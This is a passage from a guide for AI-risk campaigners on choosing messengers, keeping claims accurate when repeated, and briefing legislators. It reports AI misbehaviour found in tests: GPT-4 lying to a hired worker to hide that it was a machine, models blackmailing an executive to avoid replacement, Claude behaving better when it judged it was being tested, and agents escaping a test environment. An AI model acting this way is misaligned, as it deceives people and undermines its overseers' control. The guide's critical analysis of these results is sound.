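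Team Human states that nobody received money for joining. Some of its creators have separate sponsorship from the Center for AI Safety for videos about AI, and they must label it. The label doesn't show whether the sponsor approved the script or whether the presenter agrees with it. A label on one video also wouldn't disclose an arrangement like the Frame Fellowship's, which affects the balance of a whole channel for two months. A creator could explain all this in two spoken sentences at the start of a video.

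Readers need the same information from journalists. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* disclosed the outlet's link to the Future of Life Institute. The *Washington Post* article about creators that ran in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* disclosed the *Post*'s partnership with OpenAI.

### Ten million views for one word

The pursuit of views, as well as sponsors, can influence what creators say. Drew Spartz, one of Team Human's three founders, made a video for his YouTube channel about a laboratory test in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. Few people watched it at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and by his account the video later reached 10 million views.

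Spartz took the new word from a detail in Anthropic's research paper. But most people who scroll past a video see only its title, and this one contained the most extreme result with none of the conditions. His story is not a controlled test, since YouTube might have recommended the video more widely for other reasons. But it does show how a creator learns to associate extreme titles with wider reach, and someone whose income depends on views has little reason to change the title back.

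Spartz has since turned to narrative videos about how AI might take over the world, and says stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Emotional appeals can also draw blame for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This does not show that the book, or any video, caused the attack, and OpenAI benefits if critics soften their language. A campaign should still expect questions about such cases.

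### Company heads who warn about their own products

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both inside knowledge and a financial interest, as Musk does. They signed the extinction statement in 2023, and IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) quoted an analyst who called it "without precedent" for entrepreneurs to warn that their own technology could wipe out humanity.

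People have continued to suspect that such warnings are advertising, or a bid for rules that hurt smaller rivals. In 2023 critics said that Altman's proposal to license AI developers could give a handful of companies a near-monopoly. Two years later, Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and that the two sides hold different beliefs about the technology.

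People who sincerely worry about AI can still be accused of hypocrisy. Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI is very dangerous, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical because its existence makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about systems he was building, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

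Anthropic has long argued that theory alone cannot make AI safe. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that its founders believe a company has to build advanced models to lead on safety. The company has also said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI developer, including itself. In July 2026 Amodei joined more than 1,000 employees of AI companies in asking the American government to help develop ways to slow the most advanced work. Altman did not sign, but said that the industry might have to slow down and should do so in a way that did not feel like "regulatory capture" or "collusion", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

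The sharpest dispute came when Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising about $81 billion. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself. The signatories include Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster.

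Their best evidence comes from Anthropic's own documents. Its investor filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The company had warned the public that the same process, taken to its limit, might increase the risk of losing control. In February it had also dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is an accusation about conduct, not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

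The filing does not prove that the warnings are false, because someone can believe that a technology is both profitable and dangerous. Warnings can also be used against a company in court. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that earlier in November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and quoted leading figures at all five acknowledging severe threats. That legal risk makes such warnings an odd way to advertise, though a company might decide that the publicity is worth it.

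Campaigners, too, use company heads selectively. Team Human cites the heads of the four leading AI companies as supporters of a slowdown, yet six weeks after Team Human's launch the Center for AI Safety was urging people to reject one of those companies' claims to be safe. These positions are consistent if campaigners treat the warnings as admissions against the speaker's own interest, but not if they present the same person as a trustworthy guide and then, a month later, as a cynical salesman.

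### Checks before approaching anyone

- Ask the person to explain, without notes, what they fear and how likely they think it is. If their real concern is lost jobs or copied voices, invite them to speak about that.
- Find out what connects them to the subject, and whether they are willing to talk about it in public.
- Read their past statements on AI and on party politics, and decide which part of the audience will stop listening when it hears the name. A second messenger from the other party helps only if both will support the same sentence.
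- List their financial interests, including shares, sponsors and work for AI companies, and tell them who funds the campaign.
- Agree in writing who approves the script, the title and the thumbnail image, what the disclosure will say, and who will publish a correction.
- Ask how they would answer a reporter who says, "Do you believe this yourself?" If an honest answer would embarrass the campaign, choose somebody else.

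## Preparing claims that stay accurate when repeated

Whoever drafts what a public figure might say about AI should expect most of it to disappear when it is repeated, as most of the facts about triclosan did when volunteers passed them on. Conditions are especially easy to lose, because a sentence usually still makes sense without them. One way to check a draft is to cross out its ending and ask whether the rest is true. If it isn't, the drafter has to move the ending to the front or make the claim more modest.

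### "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry"

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut with more than a million Twitter followers, posted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had built this knowledge into the model or programmed it to learn the subject. He said it had "decided to teach itself" and then shared what it knew with anyone who asked. He warned that something was coming and that "we aren't ready".

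Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence was incorrect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy, accused him of "perpetuating fear-mongering", according to VentureBeat.

Murphy was partly right. A language model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a program feeds it text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. OpenAI's engineers wrote that program and chose the text, but they did not write rules about molecules. The text contained a lot of chemistry, so as the model got better at predicting it, it also got better at answering chemistry questions. Developers can't reliably foresee which abilities a larger model will gain this way. In 2022, researchers at Google listed abilities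 that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. A Stanford group replied that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, but did not dispute that the abilities were real.

He was wrong that the chatbot decided to study chemistry. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell explains that the chatbot contains no agent that could form such an intention, and that its training data included texts about chemistry. In the closest published result from those months, the chemist Kevin Jablonka and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, could match or beat specialised programs at some chemical predictions when data were scarce, but only after they had trained it further on chemical examples.

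The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* traces Senator Murphy's claim to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. In a talk that month, they had said much the same about research-level chemistry. The only evidence that Murphy got the claim from them is one unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation", so the link is plausible but not established.

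Some of the corrections were also wrong. The Daily Beast wrote that ChatGPT can't teach itself "really anything at all", because it predicts text like a phone keyboard. But prediction is only the training task, and a model may have to learn a lot to do it well. Vice reported that a note Twitter users attached to the post called ChatGPT "a system of averages". Anyone who believed either description would have struggled to explain how later models solved open problems in mathematics. Even Mitchell's "every sentence" went too far, since nobody had programmed chemistry into the model in the ordinary sense, and "we aren't ready" is an opinion.

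Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech". He thought the critics wanted to bully politicians out of regulating. Mitchell wished she had been more polite, but said that she and many of the other critics favoured the transparency rules he was calling for. Murphy did not drop the subject after the quarrel, and Perrigo (2025) profiled him in *TIME100 AI 2025* after he published an essay accusing AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people that could put many of them out of work.

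A version that keeps what was right in his post is no longer than the original:

> ChatGPT learned chemistry from text that people wrote. Nobody programmed the rules of chemistry into it, and its makers can't fully predict what the next model will learn.

### "Half of AI researchers give a 10 per cent chance of extinction"

Harris and Raskin also used this claim, and asked their audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers said it had a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, complains that Harris, Max Tegmark and Yuval Noah Harari all repeated a false claim.

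The figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 its staff wrote to about 4,270 researchers and received 738 responses, some of them partial. Among other things, they asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, so about half of those who answered gave at least that. The popular version dropped disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive but with no say over their future.

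Critics also noticed that fewer than 200 people had answered this question. This objection is weaker than it sounds because each respondent gets one of several versions of a question at random, as Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A small random group gives a less precise result than a large one, but doesn't bias it in either direction.

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey twice.

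| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer, general question | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 48% (for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 38–51%, depending on the question |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 51% |

The general question refers to extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI. The 2023 range comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the new survey. The latest figures support the claim better than those available when Harris and Raskin made it. But "extinction" is still too narrow, and "AI researchers" refers only to the minority who replied. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies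 are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list.

The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent for the general question but 10 per cent for the one about people failing to control AI. The general question includes extinction through loss of control, so the answer to it should be at least as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents were giving a rough impression. Grace says that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

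Some researchers object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. He had declined to take part. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent. This largely answers the suspicion that worried researchers dominated the sample, but it is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because someone who thinks a catastrophe extremely unlikely may still write "5" when a form asks for a percentage.

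The 2024 respondents were split over which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 per cent choosing faster than today's and 34 per cent choosing slower. More of them had serious concerns about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent).

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment and reported that "there's a 5% chance", which presented the middle of a range of guesses as a fact. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, presumably including articles about these surveys. A journalist could easily miss this and report that AI itself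 admits to a 10 per cent chance of killing us.

Organisations also make mistakes about their own work. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the same page reports 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey.

A public figure could say:

> About half of the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss of human power.

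If the words after the last comma disappear, the sentence is less specific but still correct.

### A chief executive's "10 to 25 per cent"

Surveys at least record many people's answers to a fixed question. A personal estimate depends on one person's judgement and on the event they had in mind, which is often vague.

In an October 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. He included catastrophes caused by people misusing AI as well as those an AI system might cause by itself. He did not say that everyone would die, and he gave no date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his later estimate of 25 per cent in the same passage as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, so a hurried reader would assume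 that both men meant the same event.

The dispute that Axios was covering began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), supported him. Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the chance was more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that this is not Anthropic's official view and that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. The summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to several researchers and changes the period to "this decade", which removes about six years, perhaps because somebody merged Hubinger's estimate with Coxon's warning. Even Hubinger's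 original phrase will become inaccurate, because anyone who repeats "within the next decade" in 2028 moves the deadline to 2038, whereas "by 2036" would stay accurate.

As the table shows, such figures may have little in common. The estimates by Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams appear in a note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the panel's appear in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

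| Whose estimate | Figure | Of what | By when, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse | No date |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | No date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
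| A panel of 272 experts | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk | Harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years, if current trends continue |

Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Someone who quoted the panel as giving "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" in a conversation about extinction would have the number right, but the panel's estimate was for a far smaller event.

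Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects such figures because nobody can prove or disprove them. "Scientific claims require falsifiability", she said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Hinton partly agrees. In September he called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, so these figures express how worried a person is. The public still has reason to want to know if the head of an AI company isn't confident that the technology will turn out well, whether his figure is 10 or 25 per cent. But averaging or charting such numbers makes them look like measurements.

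The safest wording names him and uses the word "guess":

> Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has guessed that there is a 10 to 25 per cent chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, either by itself or because people misuse it.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help. In one test, GPT-4 was trying to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Boing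 Boing (2023) took this as a sign of "self-reasoning capabilities".

Later retellings make it seem that GPT-4 arranged everything by itself. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes one that calls it perhaps the "most frightening" result that GPT-4 "was able to hire a human". The essay's writer, who has no background in journalism, wondered how a program that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA could pay anyone. The answer was in a six-page document on the testers' website. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* recounts that the testers had given the model the details of a debit card with $250 on it. They had also set the task of getting a person to open an account with a paid CAPTCHA-solving service and send back the login. The Alignment Research Center's published log shows GPT-4 offering $20 for the job. The testers had suggested TaskRabbit, and later had to remind the model that it could ask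 a human for help.

The testers had not told GPT-4 to lie, though Futurism's *No, I’m not a robot. I have a vision impairment* reported that it "was prompted" to hide what it was. According to OpenAI, the testers prompted it only to think aloud, and it came up with the concealment itself. Futurism's readers could therefore blame the testers for GPT-4's lie. Readers of another version credited GPT-4 with a plan that the testers had mostly supplied.

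Both versions omitted the overall result. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, which is what the testers had wanted to find out. By now that result is old too, and nobody should use it to reassure people about current systems. A short version could be:

> In a 2023 test, GPT-4 lied to a hired worker to hide that it was a machine. The testers had suggested the hiring and supplied the money, but nobody had told it to lie.

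### Anthropic's blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 AI models from several companies. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the replacement. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
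|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, used blackmail less often. Both misunderstood the original scenario, but in an adapted version o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

These rates show that models from competing companies could choose to harm someone without being told to, so the problem was not specific to one company's training. They don't measure how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, because the researchers built the situation to find out whether it could happen at all. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. "AI resorts to blackmail 96 per cent of the time" is therefore as misleading as using crash test results to claim that 96 per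 cent of cars crash.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This result is hard to interpret. Models may behave better when they think someone is watching, in which case tests understate the danger. Or what a model writes about its situation may be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

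Drew Spartz's popular video with "murder" in its title drew on the same research. Others have played the experiments down. In September 2026 Financial Express wrote that such tests "do not show that today's AI systems can escape into the real world". That is true of the blackmail test, but two months earlier OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Someone who read only that sentence would have wrongly concluded that AI systems could not do this.

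> In a staged test that left them few other options, AI models from several companies often turned to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

The condition comes first here, so a speaker who runs out of time will drop the motive before the staging.

### Claims that reassure too much

The clearest documented case of an overly reassuring claim is in written evidence that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023. The firm acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often call AI models "black boxes" because nobody can see how they reach their conclusions, but said that recent advances had "resolved" this.

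The research of the time supported a much smaller claim. That autumn, for example, Anthropic's researchers announced that they had found thousands of recognisable features, such as one for legal language, inside a language model far smaller than any commercial one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded the following year that researchers "currently cannot generate human-understandable accounts" of how general-purpose models arrive at their outputs. The firm's original claim presented early progress on the problem as a solution. A peer who believed it would have seen less reason to require tests before release, since inspectors could supposedly look inside the model instead.

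> Researchers can explain some of what happens inside an AI model, but they can't yet reliably say why it gives a particular answer.

Survey results can mislead in the same direction. In the University College London survey, 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their main concern. A founder could misreport this as "97 per cent of AI researchers aren't worried about extinction", but researchers who named a different main concern may still worry about extinction. The survey's response rate was 4 per cent, so a speaker who dismisses the AI Impacts results because few people replied can't consistently rely on it.

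### A volunteer's briefing sheet

In April 2026 an American volunteer, Alon Torres, published two documents for people who visit congressional offices to talk about AI risk. Visitors are meant to leave the four-page *AI Safety Briefing* at the office and keep the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a single page of phrases, statistics and answers to objections. Torres (2026) says in *Congressional Briefing Printouts* that he made them with resources from the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI.

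Torres attributes the advice on the sheet to "140+ congressional briefings". His source, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, is García Martínez's account of 140 introductory briefings for British parliamentarians and their teams. Of the people she briefed, 42 per cent were members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Torres probably changed "lawmakers" to "congressional" because he was writing for Washington. Some of the advice, such as accepting a cup of coffee, should work anywhere. But the parliamentarian attended 126 of the 140 briefings in person, whereas a volunteer in Washington will often meet only an aide. An aide who looks up the source will also have reason to doubt the rest of the sheet.

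Several other lines need repair.

| Line on the sheet | Problem | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Even the floor is 10%" | At least half of those who answered the general question in 2023 gave 5 per cent or less, and 49 per cent of respondents in 2024 gave less than 10 | "Researchers' estimates run from almost nothing to more than 50 per cent" |
| Experts disagree on how risky AI is, "not WHETHER" | Yann LeCun and others dismiss the danger of extinction altogether | "Experts disagree, and some of the most respected are worried" |
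| "If there's a 10% chance the airplane crashes, you don't fly" | Crash rates come from counting flights, while the AI figure is a guess | Leave it out |
| "Creators understand ~3%" | The sheet gives no source, and it isn't clear what 3 per cent of an understanding would be | "Nobody can fully explain how these systems reach their answers" |
| Systems are "already attempting to avoid shutdown and copy themselves" | The sheet doesn't mention that this happened in tests | "In tests, some systems have tried to avoid shutdown" |
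| Elon Musk on AI and "nukes" | He said it in 2018, and has since founded the AI company xAI | Give the year and his stake |
| "Zero US federal safety requirements" | Listeners will drop "federal", and California has had rules since January 2026 | "No federal law requires safety tests before release, though some states have rules" |

The sheet's most serious error is the "64% support" Torres writes next to his request that Congress use the defence and intelligence agencies to prohibit superintelligence. According to his longer document, the 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. People who agree with that may not want the Pentagon to enforce it. He also writes that a "former NSA" has signed. He means a former national security adviser, but a reader could think he means a former head of the National Security Agency. The statement she signed doesn't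 mention any agency.

The *AI Safety Briefing* gives two claims differently on different pages. On the first page, Torres attributes the 10 to 25 per cent figure to Amodei, but on the fourth he attributes it to "the CEOs building these systems". He also writes on the first page that "Anthropic's newest AI" escaped from its test environment, but on the third, where he cites Anthropic's report, he writes that an earlier version of the model escaped. He probably wrote the more detailed passages with the sources open and the more rousing ones from memory.

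Still, most items in the longer document have a source beside them, so an aide can check them. The sheet gives few sources, and the office only hears its lines spoken. It would have been better to apply the higher standard to the sheet. The sheet already includes some advice that would have helped, such as saying "I don't know" and not changing the message for each audience. García Martínez puts the second point more sharply: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat."

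### A template for a briefing note

A briefing note should cover one claim and fit on half a page. Each entry covers something that was lost in the cases above. The messenger should also get the original study, because giving people the source reduced distortion in the experiment on nuclear energy and food additives. The example uses the blackmail test.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
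| Claim | One or two sentences to say aloud, which stay true if the ending is lost | In a staged test that left them few other options, AI models from several companies often turned to blackmail to avoid being replaced. |
| Conditions | Which system, in what setting, and what people supplied or arranged | Sixteen models, an invented company and a planned replacement. The researchers had closed off most other ways to prevent it. |
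| Certainty | How often it happened, out of how many, and what nobody knows | Five models, each from a different developer, did it in 79 to 96 per cent of runs, and some others did it rarely. Nobody knows the rate in ordinary use. |
| Strongest objection | The best argument against the claim, in words that its supporters would accept | The scenario was so contrived that the models may have been continuing a story, which tells us little about how they behave at work. |
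| Source | Who found it, who pays them, and where to read the original | Anthropic, which developed several of the models: *Agentic Misalignment*. |
| Date | When the finding was published, when somebody last checked it, and what has changed | June 2025, checked November 2026. The companies have since released newer models, so don't say "today's AI". |

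## Briefing politicians

A member of parliament who learns about AI risk from a campaign group may repeat what she heard to voters, raise it with a minister or write it into an amendment. A mistake in the briefing can therefore end up in the law as well as in the news.

### What legislators start with

Few legislators have time to study AI or staff who can study it for them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for a task such as drafting a speech. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian thought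 that if a company built something too risky, its board would stop it.

These are one campaigner's impressions, but a survey of American officials found a similar lack of confidence. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later. Fifty-two per cent did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 per cent did. Most thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

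OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and opinion moved a long way.

| View | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56 | 74 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 |
| Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37 | 22 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35 | 55 |

The officials mainly expected more surveillance (83 per cent), more misinformation (69 per cent) and less secure data (64 per cent). Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations but disagreed more about what to do. This suggests that a briefer can describe the same risks to both parties and will meet the most resistance when recommending a policy.

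Hatz and her colleagues did not survey members of Congress, who have larger staffs and hear from more lobbyists, and their figures are now three years old. Still, a briefer should not take credit for opinions her audience already held. If three in four officials wanted regulation before anyone briefed them, their agreement afterwards that AI needs rules is weak evidence that the briefing persuaded them.

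### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI has made the best-documented attempt to brief legislators on extinction risk. It started with no contacts in Parliament. ControlAI's García Martínez first looked for members with an interest in AI, but she reached more people by writing to parliamentarians who had never heard of her. She kept writing to those who did not reply, and says that none of them got angry and some thanked her. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 first briefings. Each was meant to last about 45 minutes, and two advisers usually attended.

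She opens with the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and its list of signatories, rather than claiming herself that AI could cause extinction. A policy adviser lacks the standing to make that claim, she writes, and the listener would immediately ask "How so?" Parliamentarians read down the names and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there. If they object that company heads exaggerate to attract investors, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the employees who risked their shares to speak out. After that, she explains how developers train these systems and why they cannot fully predict the results.

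Citing the signatories is a fair use of their authority, because anyone can look up the list. But the list includes only people who agreed. Yann LeCun is not on it, and a parliamentarian can't tell from it how many researchers would have refused to sign.

At the end of the meeting, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to support its own three-paragraph statement. The first paragraph says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The second praises specialised AI for benefiting growth, innovation and public services, but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third says Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks if the government keeps "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

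MPs and staffers who saw an early version of the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so signatures were hard to get, but the number then grew steadily with each round of briefings. Once it reached 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

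Some signatories have since gone further and used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a likely large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

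### Honesty, uncertainty and next steps

García Martínez advises other campaigners not to change their message for each audience, partly because politicians notice. She also recommends admitting when a question falls outside one's expertise and saying how sure one is of each claim. She thinks being openly careful earns more trust because Parliament is full of people who sound confident.

She also learned to bring up practical steps early. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" They could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. A backbencher can question a minister, ask for a debate or support an amendment, but can't stop a company from training a model.

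The campaign does not always follow her advice on uncertainty. Its statement says that superintelligent systems "would" compromise security, rather than "could" or "may". García Martínez herself writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", a claim that many researchers would dispute, including some who are worried about superintelligence.

Numbers also lose their context when people repeat them. In her 2025 account she quotes Dario Amodei, who said on a podcast, "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work". This is very probably the source of the line "Creators understand ~3%" on the American volunteer's cheat sheet, which omits the "maybe" and presents one man's offhand guess as a finding about the whole industry.

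### Counting the campaign's successes

ControlAI's results look different depending on who is counting and what they count.

| Claim | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| One in three lawmakers gave support | García Martínez's figure for the people she had met and asked by mid-May 2025 |
| 48.5 per cent gave support | lgonza's figure a year later, which leaves out politicians who were already supporters and those who signed without a meeting |
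| 125 signatures in sixteen months | Counted from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests to September |
| "Over 100 members of Congress and staff" briefed | 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 offices |

The two success rates are compatible. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, gives the later one as about one in two. Leaving out existing supporters is reasonable for measuring what a briefing adds, and the rate may really have risen as well-known colleagues signed. But neither figure includes the people who ignored the invitation, and those who agree to meet an AI campaign group are probably more open to its case. The 93 signatories at Westminster are 6 to 7 per cent of all MPs and peers.

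The claim about Congress, which appears on ControlAI's page about its work in the United States, is literally correct, but a hurried reader will remember "over 100 members of Congress", more than five times the true number. "18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices" would have been accurate and still respectable, since most congressional offices send an aide to such meetings.

lgonza and a co-writer also compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. Both belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, ControlAI commented on their draft, and they conclude that donors should give it more money. They disclose the connection, and they publish enough figures for readers to check the ranking.

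The claim holds up in part. Zero Hour, a similar small campaign for a climate and nature bill, won the support of about 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI won about 94 a year on lgonza's dates, or 75 counting from September 2024. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after sixteen. The People's Pledge had a large advantage, since a majority of the public already wanted a referendum.

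The comparison also depends on how much each campaign asked for. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment and the parliamentary motion MPs signed for the Big Ask, the 2005 climate campaign, as a low one. But ControlAI's statement names no bill and asks the government to keep a promise it had already made. The word "extinction" did make signing risky for the first signatories, though it must have been much less so for the hundredth.

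### Support is not understanding

García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that politicians understand the issue and care about it. A public stance does show support, but it doesn't prove understanding, because a politician may sign a statement after a conversation they could not summarise the next day.

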